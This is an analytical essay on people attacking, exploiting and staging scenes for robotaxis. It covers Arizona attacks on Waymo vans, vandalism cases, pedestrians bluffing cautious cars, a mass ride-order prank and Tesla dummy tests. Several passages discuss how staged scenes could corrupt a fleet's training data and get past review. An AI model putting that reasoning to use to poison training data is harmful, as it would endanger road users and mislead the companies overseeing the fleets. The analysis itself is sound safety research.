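### Arizona: people who disliked the cars

The clearest hostility to self-driving cars comes from the Phoenix suburbs, where Waymo began testing in late 2016. Most of the vehicles were vans with a backup driver at the wheel, so they were not yet strictly robotaxis, and anyone who attacked one was also threatening a person.

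In December 2018, newspapers reported that police in Chandler, the suburb where Waymo did most of its testing, had documented more than a dozen attacks or threats over two years (Stern, 2019, *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too*). A Chandler detective later told KTAR News that there had been at least 21 attacks since 2017, but didn't explain why his number was higher (*Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area*, 2019). Waymo replied that only a handful of incidents had merited a report to the police and called them "extremely rare". Neither figure covers neighbouring Tempe, where Stern found more cases through a public records request.

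The Arizona attackers also left better evidence of motive than the crowds did. In August 2018, a 69-year-old man pointed a revolver at a Waymo van. He told police that he "despises and hates those cars" and mentioned that a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe that March. According to AI Business' *Self-Driving Cars Attacked By Arizona Residents*, he admitted wanting to scare the driver. A court sentenced him to a year of supervised probation.

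Others harassed test vans repeatedly, which takes more commitment than kicking a car outside a party. Police warned a Chandler man over several attempts to run Waymo vans off the road with his Jeep. He complained to the New York Times about the testing, but his wife said he also found it entertaining to brake hard in front of the vans. An elderly man threw rocks on four occasions in September 2017. In June 2018, a man in a battered white PT Cruiser followed a Waymo through Tempe, shouting and waving a metal pipe at its driver. He harassed two more Waymos in Chandler that month.

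AI Business quotes one resident who, unusually, objected to the company learning on public streets at the public's risk. Told that the company needed real-world examples, the resident answered, "I don't want to be their real-world mistake." That objection could in principle give someone a reason to corrupt what the fleet learns, but the attacks reported in Chandler were attempts to frighten drivers, damage vans or get them off the road.

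The harassment affected how Waymo tested its cars. After the second PT Cruiser incident, a company representative told Chandler police that such behaviour was making backup drivers switch from automated to manual driving, because they did not know what the other driver would do next. A few hostile motorists could therefore reduce self-driving on the streets they used without understanding the software. However, it was the backup drivers who decided to switch, and today's robotaxis do not carry them.

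A later attack in Tempe is harder to interpret. In the early hours one day in July 2022, a pedestrian ran at a Waymo test car, jumped on its bonnet and broke the windscreen. A company spokesperson called him "erratic". According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-3324* (2022), the test driver had already taken over and braked to a stop, and nearby police caught the pedestrian soon afterwards. But a bystander who filmed the aftermath told his followers that he suspected the car had hit the pedestrian first. If so, the pedestrian may simply have been angry about being hit. The federal filing does not rule this out, because Waymo wrote it.

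### Individuals in San Francisco and Los Angeles

The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged a 36-year-old woman with 17 counts of vandalism, alleging that she slashed the tyres of Waymos on 17 occasions between 24 and 26 June 2024. IoT World Today's *17 Self-Driving Taxis Vandalized, Alleged Tire Slasher Charged* reported timings that span nearly 31 hours, with five slashings on the first evening, nine on the following afternoon and evening, and three shortly after midnight. Prosecutors linked these counts to another case, in which she allegedly stabbed tyres in a group of three Waymos. She pleaded not guilty to the 17 counts, and the judge ordered her held without bail.

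The person charged with 17 Waymo tyre slashings may not have been targeting self-driving cars in particular. KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras* reports that police also accused the same person of attacking seven ordinary vehicles. When a tow truck came to collect an overdue rental car, she allegedly slashed the tyres and broke the windows of both, then slashed the tyres of five occupied cars on the waterfront. OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the robotaxis "are targeted due to their autonomous nature", but offers no evidence.

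Her public defender described her as "someone in need of help and not jail" and accused the District Attorney of punishing poor people on behalf of corporations. A defence lawyer has a reason to say this, but the attacks on the tow truck and the other drivers fit a personal crisis better than a protest. Even so, about 20 of the 27 vehicles in the allegations were Waymos. She may have particularly disliked them, or they may have been easier targets because most driverless cars have nobody inside to object.

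In August 2025, a 45-year-old man was charged with vandalising four cars, all Waymos, in San Francisco's South of Market district. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025), he allegedly put a cone on one car's sensors on 4 July, damaged two more cars within half an hour on 29 July, and yelled incoherently and stamped on a fourth car's windscreen until it caved in on 11 August. He faces three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one of causing less, with prior convictions. Prosecutors say he was on release in other felony cases at the time, one of which also concerned a damaged Waymo.

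If the allegations are true, the man targeted Waymos again after an arrest, which looks like a fixation on them or a strong dislike of them. The yelling suggests he was in crisis. We can't establish either from a press release, and a person can be unwell and also hate robotaxis. Waymos are also common in South of Market, so someone inclined to attack cars there would keep coming across them.

In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a 39-year-old man and booked him on suspicion of vandalism after a midday attack on a Waymo at a busy junction in East Hollywood. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* describes a video of a man standing on the car and pulling pieces off its roof lidar sensor while other cars drive around it. The Times dates the attack to Sunday, while MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026)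 dates it to Saturday. Neither outlet reported a motive, and his targeting of the sensor is weak evidence of one because it is the part that sticks out most.

### When someone is inside

In several of these attacks, the car had a passenger. Waymo said that people were riding in some of the cars whose tyres the San Francisco suspect allegedly slashed, and prosecutors say someone was also riding in the car whose windscreen caved in. Mathews recalls that a man with a hatchet earlier chased several Cruise robotaxis around San Francisco, sometimes while passengers were on board.

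The best-documented passenger account is of an attack in San Francisco's Marina District on 9 May 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, describes two men who approached a Waymo at a junction at night. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed where it was. While the men smashed the windows and climbed on top, the passenger asked Waymo's remote staff to move the car, but they declined. He later said he had feared the men would kill him. He reported a possible cut from the glass and sought therapy. The entry gives no motive for the attack.

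The staff had reason to refuse, because driving off with a man holding the bumper and another on the roof could have killed one of them. But a human taxi driver who feared for a passenger's life might well have taken that risk, and the passenger had no way to drive off himself. This caution about injuring people leaves empty cars exposed to crowds, and it can also trap a rider inside while somebody breaks in.

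These cases also weaken the idea that people attack robotaxis mainly because no one can get hurt. That may be true of some rioters in Los Angeles, who attacked empty cars, but it cannot explain the Marina attack if the men saw the passenger, who was sitting in the front.

### Waymo goes to court

Waymo has changed how it deals with attackers. In Arizona it usually did not help prosecute them. Stern found that the company showed Chandler police its video of the PT Cruiser but would not give them a copy, and told them it did not want to prosecute. Critics suggested that Waymo wanted to avoid bad publicity. A spokesperson quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity* replied that the company gave police photos and videos when it reported dangerous incidents.

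By 2024 Waymo was cooperating much more openly with police. Its cameras had recorded all 17 alleged tyre slashings, and San Francisco police reportedly used the footage to identify the suspect. Waymo thanked the police and said it was taking steps to recover its losses. It has also sued two Bay Area residents for allegedly attacking its cars, seeking about $271,000 in total damages, according to Dodds in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*.

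That is a large sum for an individual, but it would not replace two Waymos, given the estimates Mathews cites of $150,000 to $200,000 per car. The suits probably make more sense as a warning, which may deter someone who plans ahead and has money to lose. It is less likely to deter a teenager at a street party or a person in crisis, and Waymo can only sue people it can identify.

### What the attackers needed to know

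Hardly any of this destruction required knowledge of how a robotaxi makes decisions. Slashing a robotaxi's tyres is no different from slashing any other car's. Attackers may have relied on the fact that a Waymo will not drive into a person, but they could see that by standing in front of one. If protesters in Los Angeles did hail cars in order to burn them, that would be the most deliberate act in this group, but it would have taken no more skill than booking a ride.

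Some of the accused were persistent, but repeating an attack is different from planning one. The person accused of slashing 17 sets of tyres allegedly did it in front of cameras, on cars whose operator cooperates with the police, which suggests somebody who was not thinking about getting caught. A person trying to poison training data over several months would have to think about that constantly. The men who followed and harassed vans in Arizona are closer in temperament to a data poisoner, since they picked out self-driving vehicles and at least two of them did so more than once.

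Destruction is also a poor way to produce training data. The battery fires in Los Angeles passed 1,000 °C and consumed much of the cars, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). Recordings stored only on board would probably have burned too, but Waymo's staff can watch live video, so the cars may have sent some footage before they burned. Tearing off a roof sensor degrades the recording just as the attack becomes most interesting. Slashing a tyre leaves the cameras working, but they record a crime against a car that can no longer drive normally. Someone who wanted to teach the fleet a false lesson would need the car to keep its sensors, react to what looked like ordinary traffic and drive away undamaged.

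## Do people take advantage of a car that always yields?

People can hold up a robotaxi without a cone or a knife. A pedestrian can step off the kerb a little early, or a driver can take a gap that should have been the robotaxi's. The car brakes, waits and drives on undamaged, and its recording shows something close to ordinary traffic. Doing this on purpose is interference because it exploits the car's caution, but people can do it without disliking robotaxis. Most probably want to save a few seconds or see what happens.

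Before robotaxis were common, researchers predicted that people would take advantage of cars that always yield. They have since looked for this behaviour in an online game, in interviews and on real roads. It was very common in the game but is harder to find on the road.

### A game of chicken at the crossing

The argument comes from research on city planning. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

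He starts with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Both would rather lose than crash, so each does best to keep going if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other won't. A driver would always win if he could prove that he would never swerve, and would always lose if everyone expected him to swerve.

When a pedestrian and a car meet and only one can go first, the situation resembles a game of chicken. The pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision, and the driver might be drunk or inattentive. On most streets, pedestrians therefore give way even when they have the right of way, as Millard-Ball observed in an earlier summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). A self-driving car will not be drunk or distracted, and its makers have programmed it to obey the law and avoid risk, so the pedestrian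 knows in advance that it will yield. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model gave way to a conventional car but crossed in front of a self-driving one.

The pedestrian's side of the game comes down to one comparison. Stepping out pays when

G > p × H

where G is the value of the time saved, p is the chance that the car hits the pedestrian, and H is the harm if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman values her time at $18 an hour, or half a cent a second. Crossing now would save her 10 seconds, worth 5 cents, and she puts the harm of a collision at $1 million.

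| | Human driver | Car that always stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Expected harm (p × H) | $100 | $0 |
| Value of the time saved (G) | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Best choice | Wait | Step out |

Whether she gains by stepping out depends heavily on how close the car comes to always stopping. With these figures, she breaks even if it fails to stop once in 20 million times. If it failed once in a million, the expected harm would be $1, and she should wait. Nobody does this sum at the kerb. Pedestrians act on how likely they believe the car is to fail, and someone who has watched robotaxis stop every day for a year may come to treat that chance as zero.

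Millard-Ball also limits the argument to situations where the car can see far enough ahead and is going slowly enough to brake in time. At 25 miles an hour a car covers about 11 metres a second, so it cannot stop for someone who steps out five metres in front of it, however cautious its software is.

The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* pointed out that the prediction also depends on several assumptions. An important one is that people can tell which cars drive themselves, since mistaking a human-driven car for a driverless one could be fatal. People can probably recognise today's robotaxis. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in US cities with driverless cars, and 50 mentioned the sensors as a way to recognise one.

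If the argument is right, the effects could be large. Millard-Ball imagined city centres in 2050 where people cross wherever they like and self-driving cars move slowly. He thought planners might respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more of the street to pedestrians. But the model shows only the direction of the incentive and cannot predict how many people would act on it, partly because it leaves out manners.

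### Paying people to go first

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would exploit a cautious car when they stood to gain from it. They recruited 55 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each participant played 20 rounds of a driving game in which their car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and each car started closer in half the rounds.

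Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross the bridge. In the control group of 18 people, the self-driving car followed the right-of-way rules but backed off the bridge if the human drove onto it. The researchers counted it as bullying when a participant forced the car back and finished first in a round where the car had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out.

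The other 37 participants faced a car that could retaliate. It drove just as cautiously until a participant bullied it, then punished them in the next round. If they behaved in that round, the car went back to cooperating. It also honked while being bullied and throughout each punishment round.

The researchers wanted a punishment that would hurt the bully without costing the car more than necessary. They based it on a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other makes the best reply. The car's strategy solves this problem:

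maximise the car's reward, given the human's best reply, subject to: human's reward ≤ θ

Here θ caps what the human can earn. Without a cap, the car would rush across first every time. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, but that would also ruin the car's own score. With θ set at 2 cents, the car's strategy was to drive onto the bridge, block it for 18 seconds and then finish crossing.

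Of the 55 participants, 47 bullied the car at least once. All 16 bullies in the control group did it again, but 14 of the 31 in the other group stopped after the first time, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0016). The remaining 17 did it again, though most gave up after a few rounds. One participant wrote that it "only took one time" to realise that the next round would wipe out the gain.

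Most participants in the control group knew they were behaving badly. Only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car had driven fairly. One described the car as "completely submissive". But about 15% never bullied the car, even though doing so would have earned them money.

The experiment shows that people quickly notice when a car always yields, and that most will take advantage of this if they gain from it and nobody can get hurt. It probably overstates how often they would do so on a real street, because the game rewarded only speed and involved no risk of injury, no passenger in the other car, and no bystanders.

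The punishment would also be hard to copy on a real road. It worked because the car met the same person again a moment later and could respond to what they had done. A robotaxi that gives way to a pedestrian may never meet them again, and if it sat still for 18 seconds to punish someone, it would mostly delay the drivers behind it. Cooper and colleagues left open how such a policy would fit with a real car's safety features. They also couldn't fully separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn, although participants' comments suggested that the punishment mattered more.

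### Bluffing, cutting in and losing patience

Some of the earliest observations on real streets came from cars that only looked driverless. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) put a fake lidar sensor and "Driverless Vehicle" signs on an ordinary car and hid the driver in a costume shaped like a car seat. Interviews suggested that pedestrians generally believed the car was driverless.

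The researchers saw ten cases of "griefing" over four years, in five studies across three countries. The term comes from online gaming, where it means deliberately harassing other players by using the game in ways its makers did not intend. The cases ranged from playful to aggressive. In a longer paper with the same main title, the researchers proposed ways to design cars against griefing, but called them speculative.

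There were only ten cases in four years, and it is hard to turn them into a rate without knowing how many people met the car. *Ghost driver*, an earlier study by Rothenbucher, Li and colleagues that used the same kind of disguise, had 67 participants at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. If each of the five studies had about that many, roughly 3% of participants would have griefed the car. That is only a guess, but it is far below the 85% who bullied the car in the bridge game.

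Reports from companies and public agencies add examples but no rates. An industry executive quoted by Gizmodo said that drivers followed self-driving test cars closely and sometimes took the cars' turn at four-way stops. They did so even though the cars were filming them. The Minnesota Department of Transportation sponsored research on a low-speed automated shuttle amid anecdotes that drivers followed it aggressively and overtook it at crosswalks. Overtaking there is dangerous because the shuttle may have stopped for a pedestrian whom the driver cannot see.

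Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had encountered driverless cars on their own streets. Ten mentioned taking advantage of the cars, for example by cutting them off, slowing them down or deliberately stepping in front of them. One found it easy to merge in front of a "robot car" because it would stop. Another waited until the last second to step off the kerb and said, "It has gotten really fun to play with them." A cyclist rode more and more slowly in front of Cruise robotaxis to see what they would do, until one came to a complete stop.

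The driver who merges saves time, which is the motive in Millard-Ball's model. The other two gave up time for fun, so the model does not explain their behavior well. They are closer to people who stage pranks for an audience, though they seem to have been amusing only themselves.

Impatience can look like exploitation as well. Ten interviewees mentioned speeding up to overtake a driverless car, and 17 mentioned growing frustration or anger, for instance when a car got stuck or hesitated at a junction. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves. They identified over-cautious driving as one of the most prominent problems. Somebody who cuts in front of a slow robotaxi may only want to get past it, and might do the same to a slow human driver.

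The ten interviewees make up about a fifth of the 52, but that does not show how common the behaviour is among the public. Nordhoff and colleagues counted everyone who mentioned a behaviour, and some may have been describing other people. Seven of the 52 came from an online forum for self-driving enthusiasts, and nobody checked the stories against traffic recordings. Still, the interviews concern real encounters, which surveys often do not. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, 2022), 998 drivers in China and South Korea read imaginary traffic scenarios and said how likely they were to behave aggressively, which takes less nerve than stepping in front of a moving car.

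### Most people seem to be careful

Caution came up more often than exploitation in the same interviews. Nineteen people mentioned being more careful around driverless cars, 17 letting the car go first, and 15 keeping more distance from it. One said they would probably wait for the car to pass instead of crossing in front of it. These people had the same opportunity as the bluffers, but they did not trust the car to see them.

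Other pedestrians wait for evidence that the car is yielding. In a field study with an apparently driverless car, many pedestrians reported that they still relied on cues from the vehicle when they crossed (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *On face value*). Someone who steps out only after the car has begun to slow is crossing much as they would in front of a human driver.

The largest count of observed behaviour comes from motorways. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, drove a Cadillac around a fixed route in Maryland in 2019. The car looked ordinary on some trips and carried "self-driving" signs on others, with another sign showing whether the automation was on or off. A person sat behind the wheel on every trip.

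Other drivers noticed the signs. About 30% of those who passed the marked car stared at it for more than two seconds, compared with 3% for the unmarked one. Drivers took 5.5 to 6 seconds to pass the marked car, about a second longer than they took to pass the unmarked one. People in 28 passing vehicles appeared to be taking pictures.

But drivers did not clearly take more advantage of it. The researchers defined a cut-in as moving into the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the research car. Of the vehicles entering the lane, 13.5% cut in when the car carried signs and 11.8% when it did not. For tailgating, defined as following less than one second behind for at least 20 seconds, the figures were 12.2% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Drivers were less likely to tailgate when the sign said the automation was on than when it said it was off, about 10% compared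 with 14%.

This is good evidence against the idea that the words "self-driving" make everyone nearby aggressive, but weaker evidence about robotaxis in cities. Drivers in 2019 had little reason to think that a marked Cadillac would yield more readily than any other car, and motorways have no crossings where people could bluff it into yielding. A study of this size could also have missed a small increase in cut-ins.

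Research on other robots in public places is consistent with the interviews. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of people and robots in transit spaces, cites early observations of children discovering they could play with a robot's sensors. But researchers have repeatedly found that bystanders help robots by clearing space for them and adjusting to their movements.

### Does familiarity make people better behaved?

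If people play with robotaxis because the cars are new, they should do it less over time. Moore and colleagues expected griefing to subside eventually but could not say how long that would take. Some residents in Nordhoff and colleagues' study had already lost interest. One found the cars unsettling at first but was getting used to them, and another no longer distinguished between a robotaxi and a car with a human driver.

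By contrast, Millard-Ball's argument implies that people will take more advantage of the car as they gain experience with it. Someone who has watched it stop hundreds of times has much better reason to step out than a newcomer who does not know whether it will stop, and saving time remains just as useful after the novelty wears off. The bridge game fits this account, since participants typically needed a few rounds to discover that the car would yield and then tended to exploit it whenever they could.

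Some evidence from outside the game supports this. Dutch road safety institute SWOV's *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?* describes research in which cyclists who had encountered a self-driving shuttle before were more positive about it but less inclined to give way to it. Familiarity may explain both. In the US interviews, the resident who liked to merge in front of driverless cars had often ridden in them and was sure they would stop.

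Both effects could happen together. People would bluff for fun less often as robotaxis became ordinary, while those who had learned to rely on the cars' caution would cross a little earlier and merge a little more boldly. A study that counted only dramatic incidents would show an improvement even if the cars were yielding more often. Jenness and colleagues also warned that drivers might develop new habits around self-driving cars, such as passing them illegally, once the cars were common. Researchers would need counts from the same streets over several years to settle the question, with human-driven cars for comparison.

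### Telling a bluff from a mistake

A recording rarely shows why someone stepped into the road. A man who leaves the kerb at the last second may be playing with the car, hurrying for a bus or reading his phone. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) treats a crossing as a series of small choices to change speed as the car approaches. Such a model can describe precisely how the man crossed. Knowing whether he exploited the robotaxi also requires knowing whether he would have crossed the same way in front of a human driver, which his movements don't show.

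Such a scene could plausibly get through the early stages of fleet learning. A last-second step off the kerb may cause the uncomfortable braking that Waymo's Critic looks for, and a reviewer would have less reason to reject a clip of a pedestrian than one of four cones on an empty road. The car should brake whatever the man intended, so a bluff is a poor form of data poisoning. It adds a true example of how some people behave around robotaxis, although enough of these examples might eventually shift how the fleet drives.

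Ordinary people who take advantage of robotaxis could do so more often than anyone who has vandalised one or disabled it with a traffic cone. A commuter who steps out in front of a robotaxi every working day would do so more than 200 times a year, compared with about 30 incidents for the man in Denver. A company would have little reason to connect those crossings or call the police. But the commuter, like the people who used cones, relies on the cars continuing to stop. The interviewees who described taking advantage of the cars talked about fun and easy merging, not about what the software might learn.

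This mild, everyday testing would make a motivated manipulator harder to find, because a staged bluff would look like many innocent ones. It would also make the manipulator less effective, because any influence pedestrians have on the next version of the software would come from the innocent recordings as well as the staged ones.

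## Who stages scenes for a joke, a demonstration or money?

People who stage a scene for a car choose a place and time, recruit helpers or build props, and decide beforehand what they want the car to do, whereas a pedestrian who bluffs a robotaxi decides at the kerb. Anyone who wanted to corrupt a fleet's training data would have to plan in much the same way. The known planners mostly wanted a laugh, a convincing video or, in crashes between ordinary cars, an insurance payment.

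### Fifty taxis and no passengers

One evening in July 2025, 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and each ordered a Waymo at the same time. The organiser, a 23-year-old software engineer, revealed the prank on X that October. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) reports that nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee and eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning.

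The organiser called the stunt the world's first "WAYMO DDOS". In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers flood a server with requests so that genuine users can't get through. Here the requests were taxi orders. He seems to have done it for fun, and Futurism's *End of the Road* judged the stunt perhaps more mischievous than malicious. The organiser wrote that he felt "back in middle school" and that people cheered whenever another car arrived. He also praised Waymo for handling it well and compared the demand to that at the end of a big concert.

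Most of these details come from the organiser himself. Hoodline (2025) placed the street near Coit Tower and described photographs of dozens of Waymos queuing there, but SFist (2025) guessed that it was near the Presidio, on the other side of the city's northern waterfront. A year later, Waymo did not answer Fortune's request for comment (Hong, 2026, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*).

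The participants in the prank used the app as ordinary customers would, except that they didn't take the ride. Nobody broke into anything, though Hong treats the prank as a warning about cybersecurity. It is better evidence on a question from the Los Angeles protests a month earlier, when people argued about whether protesters had ordered the Waymos they burned. The prank showed that a group can bring dozens of robotaxis to a street of its choice for about $250 in total. But ordering a car leaves a record of the account and payment, so Waymo could presumably identify everyone who took part.

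The group kept the prank out of the news for three months, which suggests that even 50 people can hide a staged scene from the public. They could not hide it from Waymo, which closed the area the same night. The prank mainly tested the software that sends cars to customers, so Waymo could respond by refusing orders on a few streets, without changing how the cars drive.

### Child dummies and a painted wall

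The two best-known staged demonstrations used Teslas with driver-assistance software, not robotaxis. The software requires a human to watch the road and take over when necessary.

The Dawn Project, a campaign against Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), released advertisements in August 2022 that showed Teslas hitting child-sized dummies. The campaign wanted to prove that the software was too dangerous for public roads and called on Congress to ban it. The cars were travelling at up to 20 miles an hour, according to Carscoops. Dan O'Dowd, the campaign's founder, paid for the test. He also founded Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for cars and aircraft, so critics described him as a competitor of Tesla.

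The main dispute was over whether FSD was on. The day after the news site Electrek alleged that it had "never engaged", Tesla sent a letter demanding that the Dawn Project take the video down. Tesla also accused the group of misrepresenting the technology and possibly of manipulating its footage, according to Washington Examiner's *Tesla demands takedown of videos of cars mowing down child mannequins*. Electrek (2022) added that the Dawn Project had other footage with FSD visibly active but left it out of the advertisement.

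O'Dowd refused to answer Electrek's questions and accused its writer of fabricating the story. The campaign's better reply was to point to raw data and other information indicating that FSD had been active. According to *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*, this called parts of Electrek's report into question. The claim that the software was never on therefore looks weak, although the data came from the campaign. Even so, an advertisement made of selected runs can show only that a car may hit a dummy, not how often one would.

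Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, staged the painted wall test to compare Tesla's cameras with lidar. He posted the video, *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, in March 2025. Tangermann describes a Tesla driving through a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead, and also hitting a child mannequin. Simulated rain and fog fooled the Tesla too. A Lexus with Luminar lidar passed the same tests.

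Tesla's supporters objected that Rober had used Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system, rather than FSD. They were right, as Carscoops confirmed, and the video's title is therefore misleading. Some viewers went further, including one quoted by The Express Tribune who alleged that no driver assistance was on at the moment of impact and that the video was meant to promote Luminar.

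Rober replied by posting raw footage of the wall test. Tesla Oracle, a site sympathetic to Tesla, still complained in *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) that he had not disclosed the car's model year or software version. Those details matter because newer Teslas have a different computer. The site also argued that any Tesla would have failed if the driver accelerated to about 40 miles an hour and switched Autopilot on at the last moment.

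*Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes how a different YouTuber later repeated the test with two Teslas running FSD. The car with newer software stopped for the wall, but the one with older software did not. The objection about versions was therefore a good one, but so was Rober's basic point, since at least one version of FSD also failed. Of Rober's two cars, the Lexus is probably more relevant to a Waymo, which carries lidar.

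Both demonstrators had more control over the car than a pedestrian has over a robotaxi. They could choose the car, its speed and the software setting, see the result within seconds and try again. Someone staging scenes for a passing Waymo would not know which software version it was running and would see only how that one car reacted.

### Blocking a car to reach its rider

On a Saturday morning in September 2024, a man stepped in front of a Waymo at a red light in San Francisco. He and another man then blocked the car for a few minutes and asked its passenger, a 28-year-old woman, for her phone number. She was in the front passenger seat and asked them to move, according to KQED, but the car stayed where it was. She wrote afterwards that the men had said they wouldn't let her leave until she gave it to them.

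SFist (2024) counted this as the second such incident in two weeks, after vandals spray-painted a Waymo for several minutes with a man stuck inside. That November, several young men in a car followed two sisters riding home in a Waymo at night, honking and shouting at them. One of the sisters had chosen robotaxis because she felt safer without a strange man at the wheel, but Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that she now wished she had had a human driver, who could have changed the route.

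These men did not need a plan. The first pair apparently saw a woman alone in a car with no driver, and one of them stood in front of it. They belong in this section because, unlike most vandals and cone protesters, they used the car to get something from the person inside. A robber could exploit the car's caution in the same way. In each case the men targeted the passenger, so what the car's software might learn from the encounter would not have mattered to them.

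### Is anyone staging crashes with robotaxis?

In a staged collision, someone causes or fakes a crash to claim on insurance. Criminals already do this to people who drive for a living. In November 2025, the California Department of Insurance announced that four people had pleaded no contest to insurance fraud and assault charges over a collision aimed at a rideshare driver (*Multiple individuals convicted on felony charges for orchestrating auto-fraud collision*, 2025).

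There appears to be no proven case of this kind of fraud against a robotaxi. Ethos Risk's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Be Used to Stage Accidents?* likewise says that large-scale fraud involving self-driving vehicles has not appeared yet. Ethos Risk sells services to insurers, so it would have good reason to publicise a case if it knew of one. In at least two reports, however, Waymo suspected that someone had touched its car on purpose.

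In July 2024, a Waymo leaving a parking garage in San Francisco stopped for a cyclist. Waymo told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the cyclist passed in front of the stationary car, slowed, reached out and touched it. Then, according to Waymo, the cyclist backed the bicycle up slightly, dropped it and fell. An ambulance reportedly took the cyclist to hospital. Waymo wrote that the event "may involve intentional contact" but did not allege fraud.

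The other case happened in Los Angeles at about four in the morning that November. A driverless Waymo slowed for a pedestrian, who crossed safely, then turned round and approached the car as it began to pull away. The pedestrian later claimed a minor injury. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces the report Waymo filed under the Standing General Order (SGO), a federal order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Here too, Waymo suspected intentional contact but could not say whether the person and the car had touched.

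Waymo wrote both accounts and has an interest in blaming the other party. Either person could have been confused, ill, angry or actually hurt. The cyclist may not have asked for money, since the report does not mention a claim. In a third filing, copied by Platform Aeronaut, two people in a car did make an insurance claim, saying that a pick-up truck had hit them because of how a Waymo behaved. Nothing in the filing suggests that they were lying.

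A robotaxi has some attractions for a fraudster. It brakes reliably, it has no driver who could contradict the story, and a large company insures it. The difficulty is the recording. Ignoring the cost of preparation, a fraudster comes out ahead on average when

(1 − d) × R > d × L

where d is the chance of getting caught, R is the payout and L is what getting caught would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim pays $20,000 and that a conviction would cost the fraudster the equivalent of $50,000. Against a driver with no camera, the chance of getting caught might be 10%, and the average gain would be $13,000. If a robotaxi's cameras raised that chance to 60%, the fraudster would lose $22,000 on average. The gamble stops paying once the chance passes about 29%.

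Waymo's procedures probably do raise it. When the car detects a collision, it notifies the company's support team, which reviews and confirms the crash, according to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*. Staff may also be watching live. FindLaw describes a case from July 2026 in which a remote employee looked at the camera feeds and called the police about two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly firing a toy gun out of the window.

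But camera footage can't resolve every claim. In both suspicious cases, Waymo could describe the person's movements in detail but still did not know whether there had been an impact. A recording also can't show whether somebody's wrist hurts. A fraudster who provoked a very light touch and made a small claim might therefore still get paid, particularly if the company thought arguing would cost more than settling.

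### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

Money could also motivate people whose jobs are at risk. The Denver man's leased car has prompted speculation that he was a driver losing fares, and the Chinese city of Wuhan has many more people with that grievance. By the summer of 2024, the technology company Baidu was running more than 500 robotaxis there under the name Apollo Go, and the city had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024), a Bloomberg report, found that a robotaxi ride of almost 10 kilometres cost about 14 yuan ($1.93) after a discount, roughly a third of the price of a premium taxi with a human driver.

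The opposition went through official channels. One taxi company signed a statement saying that the technology "makes the lower class hungry" and asked for tighter limits on where the robotaxis could operate. Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers* reported that local drivers petitioned the city's transport authority and that four of 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income. Some drivers told Bloomberg they weren't worried, at least while the fleet was small.

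None of these reports describes taxi drivers sabotaging the cars. Bloomberg saw a couple on a motorcycle swerve in front of a robotaxi and force it to brake hard, but did not explain the manoeuvre or link the couple to the taxi trade. When an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian that July, ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* reported it as an ordinary accident, and social media users mostly took Baidu's side. Sabotage could have gone unreported, since Beijing treats driverless cars as a strategic priority and local media may have been reluctant to publicise it. On the available evidence, though, taxi drivers, who had an obvious financial motive to interfere, petitioned instead.

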